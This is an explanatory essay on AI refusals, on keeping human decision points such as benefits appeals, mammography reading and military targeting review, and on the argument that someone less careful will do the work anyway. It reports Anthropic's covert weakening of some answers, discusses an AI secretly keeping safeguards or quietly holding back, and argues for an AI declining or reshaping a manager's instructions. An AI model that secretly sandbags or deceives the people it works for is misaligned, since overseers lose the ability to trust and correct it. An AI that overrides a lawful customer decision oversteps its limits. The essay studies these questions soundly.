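The models refused 77% of the time and partially complied only 4%. In 70% of refusals they gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could cause, and in 23% they gave no reason. They cited their own rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was at most 4%.

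The 1% can be compared with Pasch's finding that users punish technical refusals less than ethical ones. To keep the manager happy, an AI could pretend it was unable to remove the appeal step, but this would be a lie and would prevent the manager from arguing with the real objection. The AI could instead explain that without the step, claimants would have no way to correct mistakes in their files. This is still an ethical reason in the scheme, but it does not accuse the manager of anything.

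In 39% of refusals, the models went on to provide a safer alternative instead of just offering to provide one. Li and colleagues' AI grader had more difficulty identifying only one other feature, suggestions that the user do something more ethical. The 39% figure does not measure whether the alternatives were useful, and the study did not measure how users reacted.

### Answers from a weaker model

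Anthropic limits some help by having a less capable model reply. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and argued that it was a far better experience than a refusal.

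The filters were at first so broad that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. By then the substitute was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic explains on its support site that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also pass some higher-risk requests to a weaker model or block them.

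This approach works when the danger comes from a rare skill that the weaker model lacks. It would do little for the claimants, because almost any capable model can build a claims system without an appeal step.

Anthropic's handling of another subject is more relevant because it shows what can happen when a company hides a limit. Anthropic worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 therefore gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the release, researchers found the policy in a 319-page document and attacked it, and one former White House adviser called it "secret sabotage".

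Anthropic apologised the next day. It kept the restriction but promised to make it visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers using Anthropic's programming interface would get a reason for the refusal. Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the anger was about secrecy. But a limit that affected three requests in ten thousand damaged trust among people who might never have encountered it, because they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

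A benefits agency would have even more reason to object if the AI said it had removed the appeals but secretly kept a way to reopen cases. The agency might give the council false information about its procedures, and nobody would staff an appeal process that officially did not exist. The deception would also weaken the control it was meant to protect, because officials can't correct a decision they don't know the AI has made.

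### A claims system that keeps appeals

An oversight-preserving completion does the requested task in a form that keeps people able to review, appeal or reverse the result. For the benefits office, the AI could automate the claims decisions and include three safeguards:

- **A decision log** that records the information and rule behind each decision, and which version of the system made it.
- **An appeal queue** that sends a rejected claimant's objection to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.
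- **A way to reverse decisions** that restores missed payments and finds other claims with the same mistake.

The safeguards depend on one another. The person hearing an appeal needs the log to see why the system rejected the claim. Without the queue, an auditor might discover a faulty rule years later, but a claimant who needs the rent money now would have nobody to ask. And a successful appeal achieves little if the software can't pay the claimant or correct the same mistake in other cases.

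Before starting, the AI should tell the manager that it will keep the appeals, so the agency can object or choose another supplier before spending money on the project. When the AI delivers the system, it should explain where the safeguards are and how they work. The manager then knows that part of the instruction was not carried out and can take the matter to the council.

Whether this protects claimants better than a refusal depends on what agencies do next. Let *d* be the share of agencies that remove the appeals or go to another supplier, *h′* the harm without appeals, and *k* the harm that remains when the appeals stay:

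expected harm = (1 − *d*) · *k* + *d* · *h′*

In the earlier invented example, abolishing appeals left 100 wrongful rejections uncorrected each year, and four in five agencies that were refused the full system got it elsewhere. Suppose that the automated system's smaller appeals staff would still leave 20 of those 100 rejections uncorrected, and that half of the agencies that receive a system with appeals end up without appeals.

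| The AI's response | What the agency gets from the AI | Expected wrongful rejections left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Automated decisions without appeals | 100 |
| Refusal | Nothing | 80 |
| Oversight-preserving completion | Automated decisions with appeals | 60 |

With these numbers, keeping the appeals does less harm than refusing as long as fewer than 75% of agencies remove them or leave. The maker should also lose fewer customers than it would by refusing, because the agency gets most of what it wanted. But the agency still has to pay people to hear appeals, and a rival that abolishes appeals can offer larger savings.

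### Removing the safeguards later

An agency may find it easier to delete one step from a finished system than to have a new system built elsewhere. If 90% of agencies deleted the step, the expected harm would be 92 wrongful rejections, more than if the AI had refused. The AI would have done nearly all the work of automating the office, and these agencies would have removed its safeguards at the next software update.

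In a new conversation, even the same AI might agree to remove "a redundant review stage" because it doesn't know what the stage is for. The AI that builds the system can make this less likely by explaining in the code and the manual that the stage is the claimants' only way to challenge a rejection. A contractor or a second AI that opened the file would then see the explanation too.

The log could also record who turned off the appeal queue and when, and the AI could propose that the council receive a copy. A determined manager could still turn off the queue, but someone would have to defend a change that might otherwise go unnoticed. The agency has its own reasons to keep the log, since it needs one to find faulty rules and justify its decisions in court.

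The AI could make the safeguards much harder to remove by scattering them through the code or making the software fail without them, but an agency that discovered this would rightly call it sabotage. If the AI instead tells the manager where the safeguards are, the manager also learns what to delete. That risk seems worth accepting, because a city may have the legal right to abolish appeals, and a supplier that made this technically impossible would be taking that decision away from the council.

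### When small concessions add up

The agency can gradually weaken the appeal process without ever deleting the appeal queue. It might ask the AI one year to halve the time claimants have to appeal, the next year to draft the rulings, and later to show the remaining official only a summary of each case. The AI could reasonably agree to each change, since appeals still exist. But if the process corrects 100 wrongful rejections a year and each change reduces that number by 10%, it will correct only about 35 a year after ten changes.

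Safe-completion training could make this problem worse because its reward lets a model trade a little safety for more helpfulness. Suppose keeping appeals scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while abolishing them scores 1 for helpfulness. A grader that considers only one office might see abolition as a minor harm and score it 0.9 for safety. Abolition would then earn a reward of 0.9 and keeping appeals 0.8, so the model would learn to abolish them. To reverse this, the maker would have to score abolition below 0.8 for safety, perhaps by telling the grader to consider what would happen if thousands of offices did the same.

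The finding that safe completions fail less severely is also less reassuring for gradual disempowerment, which consists largely of mild failures. Milder failures are a real improvement with biological weapons, because a vague answer is much less dangerous than a detailed one. But in gradual disempowerment, a model with frequent mild failures could do more damage than one that occasionally made a serious mistake everyone noticed.

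A better rule would compare each change with a fixed minimum instead of with last year's system. For the benefits office, the minimum might be that every rejected claimant can reach a person who has time to read the whole case and the power to overturn the decision. An AI following this rule could agree to a shorter form or a faster timetable, but would object if the official reviewing the case could see only summaries. It would need a record of earlier changes, which the agency could keep with the decision log.

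A fixed minimum protects one office at a time. The AI's maker might notice appeals weakening across many cities, but only by examining its customers' work over several years. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 for safety purposes and deletes almost all of it after 30 days. Deleting it protects customers' privacy, but 30 days is far too short to see appeals disappear from one city after another.

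## What it costs to keep human decision points

A human decision point is a step in an automated process where a person must make a decision before the process continues. A benefits office keeps one if every rejected claimant can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision, because a contested rejection is not final until someone rules on it. Keeping such a step takes time and adds to wage costs. It can also make decisions more or less accurate, depending on whether the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

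### A one-minute AI and a five-minute reviewer

Suppose an AI settles a claim in one minute, and the office's only reviewer needs five minutes to check one. The AI alone settles 60 claims an hour. If the reviewer has to check every claim, the office finishes only 12 an hour, a fifth as many. If the reviewer checks one claim in ten, that takes 30 minutes of every hour, and the office still finishes 60. In general,

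claims finished per hour = 60 or 12 / *f*, whichever is smaller

where *f* is the share of claims that the reviewer checks. Review begins to slow the office down when *f* passes 20%.

Claimants notice delays before that point. If the AI picks claims for review at random, several will sometimes arrive close together and have to wait for the reviewer. The average wait is two minutes when the AI picks 10% of claims and about 18 minutes when it picks 18%, even though the reviewer still has some free time at the higher rate.

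The office can also avoid the delay by paying five reviewers to check every claim. But many offices would not need that many. A city with 10,000 claims a year receives about five per working hour, and one reviewer can check 12. Checking them all would take 833 hours a year, which costs about $33,000 at $40 an hour. The drop to a fifth of the AI's speed matters only where work arrives as fast as the AI can do it.

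The effect on accuracy depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of claims the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils:

mistakes removed per claim = *e* · *c* − (1 − *e*) · *s*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's mistakes and spoils 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, the reviewer fixes 60 and spoils 18. If the AI improves and gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 6 and spoils about 20. At these rates, review adds more errors than it fixes once the AI's error rate falls below about 3%.

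### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can check before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

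The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

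For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number with a human review rose from about 89 to 211, but the number without one rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after He and colleagues adjusted for size. The company avoided a larger delay by letting much of the work skip human review.

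Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that reviewing less did the company little harm. But that measure misses security holes and code that nobody can maintain later, and He and colleagues do not rule out such problems. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and pushed unusually hard for their use, so other companies may have cut review less.

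Human review has also declined in public code, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 collections of AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so prolific contributors may account for much of it. Among people who operate fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference.

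AI writes most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

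The 88% figure suggests that a company in a very competitive market can keep people involved, but it is weak evidence that the company does so deliberately. If people are there because the AI can't yet finish the work alone, their role may disappear as the AI improves. Steering a change is also different from checking it, since someone who tells an AI what to build may never read the result.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

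A large randomised trial has tested the effect of reducing human review in a medical screening programme. European programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes screening programmes as short of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

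The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each image scored 1 to 9, and two read each image scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

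*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

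| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The fall in interval cancers is less certain than AusDoc's headline suggests. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly met its standard that AI must not raise the rate by more than 20%.

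Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. Earlier detection could still help many of these women, but two years is too short to measure that.

Results from other countries are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's programme, readers' workload fell by 33.5% with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives declined. The review also reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so their results are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial's.

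MASAI is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep human decision points, because it removed almost half the readings while a radiologist still looked at every image. The trial therefore supports replacing most second readings with AI, but it didn't test what would happen if nobody read the low-risk images. A hospital that wanted to cut costs further that way would need separate evidence.

### When people improve on the AI's decisions

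*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and did better in tasks such as writing. Adding a person helped where people were more accurate than the AI and hurt where they were less accurate, as the formula for the reviewer predicts.

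Studies of hiring and bail had already found that people often override good advice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could ignore its recommendations, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave.

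Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, partly by predicting whether they will return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on cases from New York City. They estimated that following it could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed dates. These figures come from simulations, for which the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

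Judges differ widely in skill, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm and 10% were more accurate. The better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A benefits office could apply this by giving reviewers information the AI doesn't have, such as what the claimant says in a conversation, and by checking which reviewers' corrections turn out to be right.

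Relying on AI may also gradually erode the skills reviewers need to catch its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. But *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not have caused the whole decline.

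All these studies measure individual decisions against a fixed goal, such as returning to court or staying in a job, so they leave out much of what a human decision point contributes to collective control. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office introduces more errors than they fix, but notices that the AI rejects everyone whose landlord filed an old version of a form. One report to the council could correct hundreds of decisions. People also use discretion for purposes that a test doesn't measure, as when a judge releases a parent who has nobody else to care for a child. These benefits are hard to measure, so they tend to get less weight when a supplier can show that removing the reviewer would lower the error rate.

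### Targeting in the war with Iran

Delay does the most harm where an enemy can exploit it. Palantir's Maven system uses AI to help the US military find and select targets. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that an army unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting operation that had employed some 2,000 in the Iraq war. The smaller staff also leaves far fewer people who might question a target.

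The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent much longer on each. Fifty teams working in parallel, for example, would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war.

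One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI, and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

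Amodei may be right about the final decision, but a person's approval offers little protection if that person sees only the information the AI had. An officer with only an old picture of a building could not learn from it that the building had become a school, even with more time. The officer would need recent images, or a colleague whose warning could stop the strike. If the reports of ignored warnings are accurate, someone had doubts and the process gave those doubts too little weight.

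An AI that required more time for human review would raise a harder problem than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons did, because delays can let a target escape or endanger soldiers. A military customer would have a strong reason to replace it, and the people who would benefit from slower decisions are mostly foreign civilians with no influence over the purchase.

### Deciding and merely approving

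A human decision point takes very little time if the person only signs. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. Software had flagged the claims because the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Cigna disputed the reporting.

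In practice, the insurer's software made the decisions. A doctor was formally involved in each one, but nobody can read a medical file in a second. It is harder to tell how much the code reviewers in the study by He and colleagues were deciding, because an approval without comments may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading at all. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month both before and after AI adoption, while approvals without comments roughly doubled, which suggests that much of the added work got less attention.

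A person decides only if they can see the underlying evidence, have time to study it and can say no without being punished for slowing things down. How often they say no is a poor measure of whether they are deciding, because a reviewer who approves everything may have an excellent AI or may have stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, the council could slip claims it knows are wrong into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches, which would measure the correction rate *c* directly.

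The distinction matters for competition because customers can keep the cheap version of a human decision point and drop the expensive one. An AI maker that requires "human approval" in its terms could keep nearly all its customers while protecting almost nobody. An AI disposed to protect human decision points would have the same weakness if it only checked whether a person signs off. It would also have to ask how long the person has for each case and what information they receive.

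### What review would cost the benefits office

Suppose caseworkers used to spend two hours on each of the city's 10,000 claims a year, at a total cost of $800,000, and the AI contract costs $200,000. Suppose also that 1,000 claimants appeal, each appeal takes two hours, and 100 of those appeals reveal a wrongful rejection.

| | Yearly cost | Saving compared with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without appeals | $200,000 | $600,000 |
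| AI with appeals | $280,000 | $520,000 |
| AI with appeals and a five-minute check of every claim | about $313,000 | about $487,000 |

Appeals reduce the saving by only 13%, and the city pays $800 for each wrongful rejection it corrects, which is probably less than the claimant would lose in housing benefit. But the $80,000 cost of appeals is 40% of the contract price, so a maker whose AI insisted on them would find it hard to win the city back with a discount. If changing suppliers cost less than $80,000, the city could recover the expense within a year. Whether it would switch depends on how much the manager cares about the budget and how much trouble wrongful rejections cause the city, for instance when families who lose their homes need emergency shelter.

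The delay from these safeguards would hardly matter to the city, since one reviewer could keep up with its claims. A software company competing to release features has more reason to resent a delay, and its developers can easily switch coding tools. Customers are therefore most likely to leave over human review in fields where work arrives quickly and small delays help rivals. Science may be becoming one of these fields, since Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck in research.

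The shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a strong reason to want fewer readings, but not necessarily to remove doctors. Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final MASAI results, said in a news release quoted by AJMC (2026) that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. A hospital may also prefer to keep a doctor responsible, because patients expect it and someone has to answer for a missed cancer.

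Laws can reward human review more reliably than customers do. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, so health insurers there can't leave that decision to an AI. The European Union's data protection law generally restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't necessarily avoid the law by having an employee routinely follow the score.

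Liability insurers could add to this pressure by charging less for systems with a human decision point. But they would have to verify that the reviewer really decides, since otherwise a system whose reviewer signs off in 1.2 seconds would qualify for the discount. They would also care only about mistakes that lead to claims for damages. Rejected benefits claimants are unlikely to sue, so an insurer might see little difference between an office with appeals and one without.

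## The argument that someone less careful will do it anyway

If neither customers nor insurers reward an AI for protecting appeals, its maker may wonder why the AI should object at all. The benefits manager can get the claims system from a rival, and the rival may build it badly. The replaceability argument is the claim that refusing is pointless because someone less careful will do the work anyway. For the benefits office, it runs as follows:

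1. The agency will get a claims system without appeals whether or not this AI builds it.
2. Any other builder will do the job worse, for instance by making more mistakes or keeping no records.
3. Only the results of an action matter in deciding whether it is right.
4. Therefore, this AI should build the system.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But if other builders would do the job equally well, the argument shows only that refusing changes nothing, so the AI could refuse for some other reason without making any claimant worse off.

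### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends the view that only results matter, and Bernard Williams attacks it, partly with a story about a chemist called George.

George has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

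Williams thinks a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept, and doubts that this is the right answer. In his view, people have a special responsibility for their own actions. If only results matter, George is as responsible for the other chemist's work as for his own, because he could have prevented it. His opposition to these weapons then stops guiding his actions as soon as someone else is ready to do worse. Williams argues that a person who reasons this way loses his integrity.

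A related reply is that George would be complicit. A hired killer can't escape blame by pointing out that the gang had another killer ready. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity, for *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, that the engineers who had to build military systems felt "morally complicit".

Neither reply will persuade someone who thinks only results matter, because both depend on that being false. It is also unclear whether an AI has any integrity to lose, but the people who train and sell it do, and they decide whether it will build systems without appeals.

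### Glover's search for a better reply

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in Glover, 2003), Jonathan Glover looks for an answer to this argument that even someone who cares only about results could accept. He points out that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, so the argument would excuse almost anything, but he also finds it hard to refute.

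Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the weaker excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

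This answers a maker who says that one office without appeals hardly matters among thousands. It doesn't answer the replaceability argument, because if one bandit stayed home and another took his place, the villagers would lose just as many beans.

Another familiar reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons's objection that a fair description of George's choice must include that another chemist would take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if every chemist accepted such a job whenever someone else would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as before. Smart objects more bluntly, calling it "rule worship" to follow a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good.

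Glover also considers a principle he takes from the Russian dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: lies may enter the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover admires people who live by this but worries that other people suffer so that they can keep their hands clean. He concedes that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance was well worth the risk, even judged only by its effects in Russia.

Glover thinks the most promising reply is to look for side effects that the argument leaves out. Someone who refuses a weapons job may find more useful work, make such jobs less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against them without seeming hypocritical. But he accepts that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers, these effects may be too small to justify refusing.

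### From one chemist to a widely used model

Some of these side effects are weaker for an AI. George frees himself for other research by refusing the weapons job, but an AI that refuses the benefits manager gains nothing comparable, because it can serve any number of customers at once.

An honest AI also can't take the job and secretly work slowly, which is what makes George's acceptance attractive. Glover warns that this would require constant pretence, which might spread to the rest of a person's life. Anthropic rules it out for Claude, which should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back. If Claude agreed to build the claims system without appeals, it would therefore have to build it well. The claimants would benefit from fewer mistakes and better records, but not from Claude secretly holding back.

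Other side effects are much stronger for a widely used model than for George. Williams thought George's decision would set no precedent because George was not a public figure. A widely used model's behaviour is public, and its maker chooses a disposition that will shape its answers in millions of conversations. The question of what would happen if everyone did the same, which is hypothetical for George, is practical for the maker because every copy of the model will tend to act alike.

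Suppose 1,000 agencies ask the model to abolish appeals and, as in the earlier invented example, four in five would get the system elsewhere if refused. The replaceability argument is right about 800 of these agencies and wrong about 200, but the model can't tell from a conversation which group an agency belongs to. If it reasons in each case that the agency will probably find another supplier, it will comply every time, and claimants at those 200 agencies will lose appeals that a refusal would have preserved.

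A refusal by a popular model could also affect prices and norms. Contractors who build on the model would have a reason to include appeals in their standard product, and a version without them would become a special order that costs more. If the model complied, rivals could point out that even a cautious maker saw nothing wrong with abolishing appeals. Glover calls self-reinforcing effects spirals, as in a run on a currency, where each person who sells gives the next a better reason to sell.

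These effects are plausible, but Williams warns that people often accept weak evidence for remote effects when those effects support the respectable answer. So a maker should not assume that every refusal changes an industry's norms.

### When the user says a rival will do it

The manager may tell the AI that a competitor has already agreed to build the system. The AI usually can't check this, and if it complied whenever it heard such a claim, users would soon learn to make it. The claim would then not be evidence that a competitor had agreed.

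A manager who could get the same system elsewhere at no extra cost would also have little reason to stay and argue. Some people argue because they dislike changing tools, but persistence often suggests that the alternative is slower, more expensive or worse. The Pentagon fit this pattern when it threatened Anthropic even though xAI had already accepted its terms.

In another of Williams's examples, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot but offers to free the rest if a visitor named Jim kills one of them. Williams writes that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because he could still choose not to shoot. In the same way, the manager can still choose to keep appeals, so the decision is the manager's even if the AI can predict it.

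Whether someone else will do the work depends on how many suppliers there are. Suppose the agency can choose among three models, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing. If one refuses, there is a 25% chance that the other two will as well. With ten models, the chance that the other nine will all refuse is only about 0.2%. Models with similar training would all refuse more often than this, but a single capable open-weight model with its refusals removed would do the work for anyone who can run it.

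Even so, a substitute may cost more or take time to set up. The agency may reconsider in that time, or the council may hear about the plan.

### Project Maven after Google left

Project Maven is a rare real case in which a supplier refused, others took over, and reporters later reconstructed what happened. The US military started it in April 2017 to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson said the project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, saw Google as the best possible supplier. Google began supplying recognition algorithms and what Cukor hoped would become a digital map to display their results.

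Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in spring 2018. On 1 June, executives told staff that the company would not renew its 18-month contract but would keep working until March 2019, according to The Intercept (2018). Not renewing could have cost Google far more than the contract's current value, because executives had thought the work could bring in $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019).

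More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's Pentagon work, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Google's nine months' notice gave the Pentagon time to choose among them. Google even put the new supplier through its internal ethics review and approved it. The company had refused to take part itself, as Solzhenitsyn urged, but it had not tried to stop the work.

The algorithms stayed in use after Google's contract ended. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, explains that another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, so a routine acquisition interrupted work on the algorithms that had continued after Google left.

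Cukor turned to Palantir for the digital map. Competing with other firms, Palantir built a pilot over about six months that became the Maven Smart System. By September 2020, Palantir had a Maven contract worth $91.2 million, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the project.

The documented delay to the map was therefore months, and the delay to the algorithms is unclear. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and one Maven team member wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. It is hard to be confident that he is right. The strike did not use Maven, but Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and nobody knows whether a faster programme would have recognised the victims as civilians.

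In 2018 Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, predicted that the replacement would be a "far less capable product" that might endanger soldiers. The product was poor for years, but by 2022 US forces were using it to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. It later spread to every branch of the US military.

Google's departure may have made a less careful replacement more likely, but not a less capable one. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be shrinking, and one member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Google's refusal helped a company with fewer doubts about military work become the main supplier. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If Google had stayed, it might have designed a system that encouraged more thought, though the Pentagon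 might have overruled it.

### What the protest changed at the Pentagon

Counting replacement suppliers doesn't capture all the effects of the dispute. According to an internal memo from June 2018, the Pentagon had "stumbled unprepared" into a public argument and risked alienating the experts it needed. General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, later called Google's exit a "little bit of a canary in a coal mine" and blamed the project's lack of openness, according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*.

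The Pentagon asked an advisory board of technology experts to propose principles for military AI, and in February 2020 it adopted principles based on their advice. The dispute also halted, at least for a time, officials' discussion of whether to tell weapons engineers more clearly that existing policy allowed autonomous weapons. These results concern how much control people keep over weapons, so they may matter more for gradual disempowerment than the few months Palantir needed for its pilot.

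The principles did not stop Maven, and the pause in the discussion did not prevent autonomous weapons. Much of the effect also came from the size and publicity of the protest. If one Google manager had quietly declined the contract, the Pentagon would have had the same trouble replacing the software but much less reason to examine its policy.

The Maven case only partly shows what happens when an AI refuses disempowering instructions. In that case a company's staff refused to build a product, whereas a protective disposition would make the product itself refuse. Maven's original task was also to label objects in video, not to remove anyone's power to decide. But the later system let far fewer people select far more targets, so the work the staff refused did end up making the military less dependent on people.

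### Google's pledge and its removal

A week after announcing its withdrawal, Google published principles for its use of AI. It promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. Microsoft won the contract, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 before it achieved much.

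Google's pledge never covered all military work, but it kept one of the strongest AI companies out of openly weapons-related projects for several years. Rivals took its place in those projects. On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance.

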